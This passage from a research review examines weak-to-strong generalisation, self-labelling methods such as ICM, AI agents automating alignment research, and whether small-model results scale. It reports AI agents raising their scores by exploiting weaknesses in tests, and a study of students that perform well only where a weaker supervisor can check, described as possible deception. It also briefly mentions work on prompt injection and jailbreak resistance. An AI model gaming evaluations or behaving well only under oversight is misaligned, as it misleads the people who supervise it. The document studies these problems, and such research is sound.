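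In the dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then transferred the resulting change to Qwen2-7B, the student. GPT-4o-mini compared the student's replies with the ones people had preferred. The student's replies won more often than those of a 7B model trained directly on the same preferences with DPO. That model is the closest thing to a ceiling, so the student's PGR would be above 1. However, Zhu and colleagues found DPO hard to tune and chose the best of five settings, so a better-tuned ceiling might have been higher.

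In another experiment, the method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 39.7 to 49.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which a model judges the responses. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, so the small model passed on a signal it had not produced, as in Feng and colleagues' maths experiments.

### What if the model labels its own data?

A useful control is to remove the weak supervisor. If a strong model can label its own examples well enough to learn from them, a good result with a weak supervisor may have little to do with the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces a method for this kind of self-labelling, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM).

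ICM looks for labels that fit together. A pretrained model sees all the labelled examples except one and estimates how likely the remaining label is. The method repeats this for every example, and prefers sets of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others. It also subtracts points for contradictions:

score = α · (sum of the labels' log probabilities) − number of contradictions

One example in the paper pairs the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty with the opposite claim. Another pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The rule against contradictions allows only one statement in each pair to be labelled true. Labelling honesty as more harmless makes it easier to predict that correct code is also more harmless, so these two labels score well together.

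The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, resolving any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The strong model then trains on the final set.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chat responses. The task was two-way classification, in which the model chose the more helpful and harmless response in each pair. The "correct" choice in the test set was the one that most of four people made. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0 per cent after training on its own labels, 65.5 per cent after training on labels from individual people, and 65.2 per cent after training on labels from GPT-4o.

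The model learned much more from ICM's labels than from an equally accurate set whose mistakes were placed at random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. Since two sets of labels with the same purity can have very different effects, purity is a less reliable predictor of how well a student will learn.

### An assistant trained without human labels

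The chat-assistant experiment went beyond classification by training two assistants that wrote free text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train one assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained the other in the same way, but with a reward model based on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products.

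A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored their replies. On average, the two assistants did about equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. In Anthropic's first version of the study, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised assistant won 60 per cent of direct comparisons, again scored by an Anthropic reward model.

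Human labels helped most on maths and coding, where answers are easier to check, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest that the human labels were better there. On chat and safety, the model's own labels were enough. But all the scores came from the developer's own reward models. If these reward models and the pretrained model rate replies by the same standards, the experiment can't show whether people would agree with the ratings.

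The unsupervised assistant still received some human direction, because the researchers chose the examples and described the task as picking the more helpful, harmless and honest output. A weak supervisor's labels may provide much the same information, by indicating which of the model's existing concepts it should use. On ordinary chat, a short description may do this just as well as thousands of labels. The MACPO results are consistent with this, since the self-rewarding student did not use the weak teachers' replies as its preferred examples and still scored about seven points higher than the naive student.

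### Where self-labelling fails

A model can't work out a preference that nothing in its instructions or training suggests. To demonstrate this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A weak supervisor would help here, because even unreliable labels could reveal the reader's taste if there were enough of them.

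*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al.) found that a model needs very little supervision to do well on the Alpaca test. With a single randomly labelled example in its prompt, the model scored within one percentage point of its score with several correctly labelled examples. The example probably showed the model the format of the task rather than what people prefer. A good result on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence for any method of supervision, including ICM.

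They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the original code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent, below chance, before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop. The original prompts also ended with a stray space that made the model less likely to answer properly, so some of the baseline scores in the ICM paper may be too low.

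With over ten times as much training data on Alpaca and on judging GSM8K solutions, models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale. Their results suggest that self-labelling quickly brings out what a model already understands about a task, while good supervision can keep improving the model.

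A more worrying failure occurs when the model settles on the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about a statement's accuracy, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy, including methods that had trained on easy questions with correct answers.

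The researchers saw a similar effect in maths. They added a note to the prompt saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while changing a solution's punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. Agreement is apparently more prominent to the model than punctuation, so the model is more likely to judge whether the character agrees with a solution instead of whether the solution is correct.

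Another experiment mixed maths solutions with political claims about what society ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method that didn't use correct labels for the task was roughly as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or the original ICM, but they note that weak-to-strong methods based on a confidence loss use similar principles. If a student is judging a statement's politics instead of its accuracy, a loss that reinforces the student's own judgement would make things worse.

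### Long-form writing, advice and research

A search of preprints published since October 2025 for weak-to-strong experiments on open-ended writing found none that tested long-form writing. The search did not separately cover advice, research or large software projects, so weak-to-strong studies in those areas may exist. It did find *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), which covers health questions, creative writing and following instructions, but without a weak teacher. Instead, a model creates its own training tasks from existing text and learns from rubrics.

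The free-text experiments described here used short continuations, summaries and chat replies. The label-repair experiment with hurried human supervisors used general instructions, but it did not involve anything like a long report or a research project either. A reader can judge a short reply at a glance, but may have to wait months for the results of a research plan, and even then may not know whether a different plan would have worked better.

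### Is there one concept to elicit?

On an optimistic reading, strong models already represent what people want, so a little supervision is enough. The books, arguments and reviews in their pretraining data contain many human judgements about what is helpful, kind or dangerous. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical version of this idea. It treats methods such as ICM as a search for behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability, and argues that this works best when the model's probabilities are close to the real data distribution. On this view, self-labelling relies on supervision that took place during pretraining.

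This reading would explain why, on ordinary chat, models could learn from their own labels and why one example with a random label was nearly as good as several correct ones. But it also makes these experiments less impressive as tests of weak supervision. If the student only needs a signal that it should be helpful and harmless, even a very poor supervisor can provide one.

Some open-ended tasks may have no single concept for supervision to bring out. People may disagree because they want different things. One person asking whether to leave a job may value security, while another values freedom, and a model trained on both people's preferences may learn a compromise that suits neither. There may also be a right answer that people can't recognise, as with a research proposal whose flaw nobody has noticed. The model may then represent both what is true and what experts believe, and labels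 from those experts will fit their beliefs better than the truth.

Both readings can be true of different tasks. The evidence favours the optimistic reading for everyday requests, where most people agree about what makes a reply polite or dangerous. The tests with political statements show how generalisation can fail when two concepts compete, even though one of them had a correct answer. A weak supervisor could show the student which concept to use, but only if its own labels distinguish between the two. If it labelled statements as accurate based on their politics, it would reinforce the mistake.

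Researchers could test this more directly by collecting preferences from two groups with different standards, such as people who want cautious medical advice and people who want a frank opinion. They could train a weak teacher on each group's choices, then see whether a strong student trained on that teacher's labels learns the group's standard or keeps the one it already had. They would score the student against a separate set of choices from the same group, so nobody would have to decide which standard was correct.

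## Do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

Apart from OpenAI's 2023 study, none of the main weak-to-strong experiments used a student with more than 72 billion parameters, and about half used one with 14 billion or fewer. The table lists the experiments from largest student to smallest, with B for billions of parameters.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Task | Source of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
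| OpenAI (2023) | GPT-4 family, sizes unpublished | GPT-4 family, up to GPT-4 | Two-way classification, chess moves, chat preferences | Benchmark answers, puzzle solutions, human choices |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.5B–32B | Up to 72B | Short answers in eight areas | Exact match |
| Yang and colleagues | 2B–8B | 70B | Maths and olympiad problems | Final answers |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B–8B | 67B–70B | Maths | Final answers |
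| Lyu and colleagues | 7B–8B | 70B | Chat replies | Reward model, people |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.5B–14B | 7B–32B | Long reasoning | Final answers |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | 0.6B–8B | 0.6B–14B | Multiple choice, maths, chess | Answer keys |
| EleutherAI | 0.5B | 8B | Two-way classification | Benchmark answers |
| Yao and colleagues | 1B | 7B | Chat preferences | Preference labels |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5B | 7B | Competition maths | Final answers |
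| Wen and colleagues | 0.5B | 4B | Two-way judgements of chat, maths and code | Hidden labels |

For comparison, Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released for download in July 2025 and has since replaced, has about one trillion parameters. That is 14 times as many as the largest student from Zhou and colleagues and 250 times as many as the one from Wen and colleagues. These ratios exaggerate the difference in computation because Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token.

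The largest student in the table is probably still GPT-4, from 2023. OpenAI has not published its size, but EleutherAI assumed about two trillion parameters when it placed its own models on OpenAI's graph. Later researchers have mostly looked for better methods using much smaller models.

### Trends within the small experiments

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests that the effect of student size depended on the model family, which makes it harder to extend results from small models to larger ones. They measured recovery, counting gains from the untrained student's score. With unfiltered labels from a one-billion-parameter OLMo teacher, recovery fell from 91 per cent for a student of the same size to 48 per cent for one with seven billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with 13 billion. With a small Qwen teacher, it rose from 71 per cent for a student of the same size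 to 87 per cent for one with 14 billion.

From the OLMo results alone, one would predict that unfiltered labels become nearly useless for large students, but the Qwen results suggest the opposite. When the labels were filtered with the trust function, recovery was at least 93 per cent for every student in both families, so filtering removed most of the effect of student size within the range of sizes tested.

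Experiments on very small models can also fail to show an effect. Agrawal and colleagues tested their combined teachers on the Pythia series, which includes models of many sizes, and found consistent gains except where the models were too small to learn anything useful from the task.

The effect of learning from a smaller model can depend on the test. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied pretraining that included distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Every smaller teacher made an eight-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but learning from smaller teachers still improved its predictions on other kinds of text and its accuracy on later tasks.

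Large projects tend to use more data as well as larger models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students learned from teachers on 8 to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when data was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Most weak-to-strong experiments use only thousands of labels, which is probably far too few for the student to lose its advantage this way, but a developer with millions could be closer to that point.

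A wider gap between teacher and student may also reduce how much the student gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain how a student that gets 60 per cent of questions right can reach 75 per cent by learning from a teacher that gets 70. It proposes that each model knows things the other doesn't, and examines this in 12 pairs, with teachers of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion. If that explanation is right, a far more capable student may benefit less, because it already knows most of what its teacher knows.

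### Nine agents search for a better method

Wen and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong student on weak labels. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each in a separate computing environment, proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

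The agents worked on chat preferences, the task with the poorest results in 2023. The training data and part of the test data came from the public collections HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest of the test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which the student had not trained on. The agents had no access to the correct answers. They sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

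Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison between people and AI was uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also depended on some human direction, as each was given a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using the model's internal activity or changing the weight of training examples. When all nine worked without these starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that they then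 scored almost three times as high as the people, which would put their score a little under 0.7.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. The method that scored 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 trained students and rewards each student for giving the same verdict when the two responses swap places. Two other methods are simpler and show more clearly where the gains could come from.

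### Keeping labels that fit the student's representations

The agents called one method Overlap Density. It had a PGR of 0.75 and selects examples in these steps:

1. Run every training example through the untrained strong model and save its internal representation, a long list of numbers. Similar examples should have similar lists.
2. Train a simple classifier on some of the examples and test whether it can predict the weak labels of the others from their representations.
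3. Find each example's nearest neighbours and calculate how many have the same weak label. If nine out of ten do, the label fits its surroundings. If only one does, the label may be a mistake.
4. Measure how close the neighbours are, and favour examples in crowded regions over isolated ones.
5. Favour examples on which the teacher was fairly confident but not certain, ideally giving its answer a probability of about 89 per cent.
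6. Combine the four scores, keep the top half of the examples with equal numbers of each answer, and fine-tune the student on their weak labels.

This resembles the theory in which the labels on similar examples outweigh a teacher's mistakes, except that it removes the outweighed labels before training. It has the same weakness when the teacher is wrong about most of a group of similar examples.

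The related filters that EleutherAI tried without success usually dropped only the 10 per cent of examples on which a classifier disagreed most with the weak labels. Overlap Density drops five times as much data and doesn't rely on disagreement alone. The agents could also use the test score to adjust their methods. The student and tasks were different too, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

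### Estimating the chance that each label is right

Another method, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It replaces each weak label with an estimated probability that the first response is better. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unknown answers and estimating how reliable the evidence for them is.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the responses. Record how strongly it prefers one each time.
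2. For each example, note the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. There are no correct answers to count, so the method chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Combine the weak label, the teacher's estimated reliability and the strong model's preference into a new probability.
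5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat. The agents used two rounds.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the teacher chooses the first response, the probability that this response really is better is:

h · p / (h · p + m · (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the first response is better according to the strong model, h is how often the teacher chooses the first response when it is better, and m is how often the teacher chooses it when it is worse. If p is 0.3, h is 0.8 and m is 0.4, and the teacher chooses the first response, the corrected probability that it is better is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 0.46. The corrected label therefore leans slightly towards the second response, despite the teacher's choice. A more reliable teacher, with h at 0.9 and m at 0.1, would raise the probability to 0.79.

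This method can rely on the teacher for some examples and the student for others, whereas the confidence loss gives the student's own predictions the same weight on every example at a given point in training. But the method needs a strong model whose initial preferences contain useful information.

### From chat to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Two of the test collections used to calculate the 0.97 score were not in the training data. However, the agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

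The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on maths and coding, where the student judged whether a given solution was correct. Each test included some problems harder than those in the training data, such as problems from the AIME competition. The researchers could change a method's settings but could not add or remove parts, so this tested only whether a method could work again with some tuning.

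According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was still twice what the researchers had achieved by tuning earlier methods. The second method scored 0.75 on maths and made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

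The next test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses were more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's news page, this test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it used EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a model of this size.

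Wen and colleagues think the test failed because the base model showed only weak preferences between the responses. If the strong model has no preference, p is 0.5. With h at 0.8 and m at 0.4, Bayes' rule then gives a corrected probability of 0.67, which still favours the teacher's choice. Without a preference from the strong model, the correction can make the labels of a better-than-guessing teacher less certain but can't reverse them, so the student gains little information beyond the teacher's labels.

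The model may have known more than this test showed. The researchers asked it to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first, and did not compare the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each response. In the self-labelling experiment, where the prompt contained many other labelled pairs, the pretrained version of the same model labelled responses well enough to train a good assistant. That experiment used different data, but it supports the view that the single-token question was the problem.

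The Decoder claims in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production", which goes further than the evidence. A gain within the noise could be zero or small but real. Wen and colleagues also don't report the teacher's and ceiling model's scores, so readers can't calculate what share of the gap half a point represents.

### Can a PGR of 0.97 be trusted?

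The agents also raised their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests, so a high PGR is good evidence for a method only if people have inspected how it works and tried it on data not used to choose it. Even without such exploits, picking the highest score from many methods tends to overstate how good the chosen method is. If 100 methods are equally good and the measured PGR of each has a typical random error of 0.05, the top scorer will appear about 0.13 better than it is. An error of this size would not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily determine which of several good methods ranks first.

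PGR makes this problem worse when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. Shi and colleagues tested one of their maths student models on 500 problems, then on 5,000 to check whether the smaller test was precise enough.

| Number of test problems | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.4 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 9.3 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 99 |

On the smaller test, the student beat the ceiling by only eight problems, and this lead disappeared on the larger one. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGR to the teacher's lower score. But if only the teacher's score had changed, PGR would have fallen to about 116 per cent, so most of the drop came from the student losing its lead. The PGR on either test shows that the method worked well. But an automated search that used the smaller test to choose between methods could pick one because of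 a few lucky answers.

A larger test set does not help if a method works only on one kind of data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using agents that trained a small model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it was processing. The agents' best method for improving the score on a single benchmark closed 71 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On a second benchmark for the same problem, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12 per cent.

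They repeated the experiment with three teams of agents working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each team improved the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. In the main experiments, agents had to improve three to five scores at once, and their top-ranked methods also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Wen and colleagues likewise recommend that agents search on several datasets and that researchers test the results on new ones.

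### Why a method may not transfer in either direction

A method found on small models may depend on a feature that larger models lack. EM Posterior used the clear preferences of a four-billion-parameter model on public data. Anthropic's much larger model, asked in the same way, did not show equally clear preferences on production data. The larger model may have been just as good at judging responses, but the method could use that ability only if the model showed clear preferences.

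Small models can also make a good method look useless. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, most ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt failed because the models weren't capable enough. The agents had good reason to abandon these ideas, but some might be the best options for a more capable student. Similarly, a researcher who tested only small students in 2023 would have rejected the confidence loss, which did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning with small students but much better with large ones.

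Methods that work on large models may fail on small ones. A method that asks the student to judge examples before training, for instance, needs a student that can already judge them. If a research group can't afford the original model and fails to replicate a result on a smaller one, the original result may still be correct.

Transferring what a small model has learned may be easier than transferring a training method. Feng and colleagues tried this with a larger student, though at seven billion parameters it was still small. They compared five versions of the small model saved during its reinforcement learning. The earliest version provided a weaker signal than the later ones, so the transfer depended on how far the small model's training had progressed.

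### Later tests on larger models

Chen and colleagues ran the closest later test on a frontier model, though it used no weak labels. Their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception, invented facts and flattery, in other models. They developed training methods on open models of about two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, the selected method also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, or at most about 33 billion parameters.

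Other agents then worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week each. An automated tool called Petri held test conversations with the models and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. The agents found their methods on these two models, so the results do not show that methods transfer from small models to large ones.

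The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best had about 2,400 examples. The trained model had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the early version had not yet gone through most of the company's usual alignment training.

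This shows that a weaker model can design useful training for a stronger one when something other than the weaker model's judgement measures the result. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

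A search of work published up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the 0.97 result and no other test of weak labels on a frontier model. The code and data are public, so other researchers could run the agents' methods unchanged on a series of open models from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Reporting the teacher, student and ceiling scores at each size would show whether the gains disappear gradually as models grow or only when the training data changes.

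## How well do the experiments stand in for people supervising more capable systems?

The supervisor in nearly all of these studies is a small model, and people make different mistakes from small models. Even an experiment with the largest available student would not test this difference. The systems people may one day supervise could also differ from today's students in what they have learned and in whether they cooperate. Most of these differences make the present results overstate how well the method would work for people, but a few make the results understate it.

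### A student that can predict its teacher's mistakes

Language models learn from human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including that person's mistakes. If people label its training data, the easiest pattern for it to learn may be to answer as a person would. The students in Burns and colleagues' 2023 study had no comparable training in predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, and Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones. If so, future systems may lack this protection against copying their supervisors' errors.

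To test this, they controlled how easy the mistakes were to copy. They took a mid-sized model's internal representations of SciQ questions, each a long list of numbers, and trained simple classifiers on them. The teacher used only the first part of each list, while the student used all of it, so the student could imitate the teacher perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers. The student did little better than its teacher, and it agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right.

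The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. The student became far more accurate than these labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn. In a third version, they added random flips to a teacher's own labels, and the student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

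They also tested an extreme case with full language models. Each prompt ended with a sentence saying that the writer thought the answer was correct or incorrect, in line with the weak label, so the student could match its teacher by repeating a word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Predicting a person's mistake on a hard question is much more difficult than repeating a word, so real supervision should reduce PGR less.

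Where the errors fall matters as well as how many there are. When the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern and began to copy it. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Errors on long questions are a realistic worry because people check long work less carefully than short work.

Before the strong model was fine-tuned, a simple classifier trained with correct answers on its internal representations scored 72 per cent on average. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way scored 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on correct answers. Weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's representations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's, but training the classifier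 still required correct labels.

On balance, imitation makes the present results too optimistic. A model that knows how people go wrong may also be better at working out what they meant, but these experiments do not test that. Imitation is probably a bigger problem in open-ended work, because a page of advice gives the student more to copy than a yes-or-no label does, including the author's style, assumptions and favourite arguments.

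### Answers that were already in the pretraining text

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had already seen science questions like those in SciQ during pretraining. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. A model could not learn a superhuman ability from human text in this way. It might gain one through reinforcement learning, for example, and that ability might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues also expect leakage to inflate the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, though they had not tested this.

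They reply with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by the object shown. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and used AlexNet's labels to train a simple classifier on each model's representations, then tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

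AlexNet, the supervisor, classified 56.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. The first student, a DINO model of the ResNet-50 type, reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of 58 per cent. The other student, a vision transformer, was more accurate at 64.2 per cent, but its ceiling was 74.9, so its PGR was only 42 per cent.

So a student can beat its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining. But the photographs showed ordinary objects, and pictures of the same object tend to look alike. A model can group such pictures without labels, so it needs the weak labels mainly to learn what each group is called. Nobody knows whether a model's internal representations separate good research plans from bad ones as clearly.

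The tests that Yao and colleagues ran on saved versions of Pythia and OLMo also do not show whether the improvement during pretraining comes from general understanding or remembered answers, because a model gains both as it processes more text.

Leakage also makes the results too optimistic, especially on everyday chat, because the internet is full of advice and people's reactions to it. Students would have less to recall from pretraining when doing truly new research, so they might gain less from weak labels there.

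### Errors that follow a pattern in the data

When people make mistakes, they are often following a misleading cue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies cues that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, contains bird photographs whose background usually matches the type of bird. A teacher trained on it may learn to classify the birds by their background. The other three datasets link age with gender, objects with backgrounds, and cats or dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. In the original training data, at most 5 per cent of the pictures broke the pattern.

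The researchers paired five pretrained image models as teachers and students, training only a final classifier on each. They varied the share of exceptions separately in the teacher's data and the student's. With a teacher trained on balanced data, more exceptions in the student's data helped. But when the teacher had learned the misleading cue, the student's advantage over the teacher shrank as the share of exceptions in the student's data rose towards half.

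Their theory, which they prove for numerical predictions, explains why. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels and represents the background quite differently from its teacher. Its improvement over the teacher is then proportional to:

(p − 1) + m · [(t − a)² − (b − a)²]

Here a is the share of exceptions in the teacher's training data, b is the share in the student's, and t is the share in the test. The number m measures how sharply exceptions differ from typical cases. The number p, which is at least 2, measures how much the teacher's representation mixes the object with the background.

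Suppose p is 2, m is 20, a is 0.4 and t is 0.5. If b is also 0.4, the improvement is 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2. If b is 0.1, it is 1 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.6, so the student ends up worse than its teacher however many weak labels it has. The term (b − a)² comes from the extra errors a teacher makes when the mix of cases it labels differs from the mix it learned on. The student removes some of the teacher's ordinary noise but reproduces these errors. A person who learned from human work and then labels the unfamiliar output of a superhuman system would be in a similar position to the teacher.

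Liu and colleagues also offer a remedy. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a penalty that limits the influence of labels it finds implausible:

penalty = (1 − s^q) / q

Here s is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If s is 0.01 and q is 0.5, the penalty is 1.8, compared with 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy. The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative gain ranged from 4.3 per cent on the face dataset to 11.7 per cent on ImageNet-9, the dataset of objects and backgrounds.

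When the teacher was biased, the remedy worked partly by discarding exceptions, where the teacher's labels were least reliable. Accuracy on the worst-performing group still rose on all three datasets where the researchers could measure it, so the remedy did not simply sacrifice accuracy on unusual cases.

Supervisors also tend to be wrong about hard cases and right about easy ones. Burns and colleagues imitated this by training models on correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same models without puzzle training. This is less encouraging than the results on school and college questions, where training on easy questions recovered most of the gain from training on hard ones.

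Changing the dataset causes similar trouble in preference tasks, which are closer to open-ended work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* aims to improve students' performance after such changes. Le and colleagues found that a reward model's advantage over its teacher could vanish on another dataset. They also tested the method in which a strong model lists considerations and a weak one chooses among them. A Llama student trained on one helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on two others, but scored 15.67 points below its teacher on new examples from the dataset it was trained on.

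Testing only on the training dataset would therefore make this method look useless and naive fine-tuning look better than it is. Across all the methods, experiments could give results that are too pessimistic or too optimistic, although the most common ones are probably too optimistic. Open-ended tasks make the problem worse because requests, styles and standards can all change at once.

### A student that does well only where its teacher can check

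So far, the student's mistakes have come from its labels or its data. A capable model might also behave well where its supervisor can judge it and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for signs of this in students with two conflicting goals. (This is a different Yang from the one who led the maths experiments.)

The student learned its main goal, preferring harmless responses, from a weak teacher's labels on 4,000 examples. In one version, it also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness. In another, training rewarded it for choosing the harmful response whenever it already leaned towards that response. A second goal can make the student worse at the first, so the researchers examined which examples it got wrong once it had both goals.

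They counted an example as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right choice a probability of at least 75 per cent. The "deception score" looks at the examples that the student gets wrong because of the second goal and would otherwise have got right. It is the share of these that are known to the strong model but not to the weak one. If there are 100 such examples and 30 are known only to the strong model, the score is 0.3.

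With GPT-2 and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Experiments that trained models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models, directly on preferences led to the same main conclusions.

A stronger student knows more things that its teacher doesn't, so more of its losses would fall in this area by chance. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect with GPT-2 XL as the teacher and found that the score grew faster than the area did. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

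A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are uncertain or often wrong on questions it can't answer, so they do little to counter the second goal. The student could therefore perform worse mainly on those questions without intending to deceive, or even having any information about what the teacher knows.

Attempts to reduce the score also fit this explanation. Using only labels that were both correct and confident did not help, perhaps because it left the student no labels in the teacher's blind spots. Passing supervision through a model of intermediate size helped somewhat, and such a model would label some of the cases in those blind spots correctly.

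Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without a second goal, but they accept that wrong labels could have caused it, so "deception" is too strong a word for what they measured. These losses are still dangerous in practice because a supervisor would not notice them, whatever their cause.

Other weak-to-strong studies generally assume that the student is cooperative. Burns and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because they expect pretrained models to be intelligent but to lack long-term goals, and so to have no reason to mislead anyone. The assumption also makes experiments easier to interpret, because researchers can attribute a student's failures to its labels rather than to strategic behaviour.

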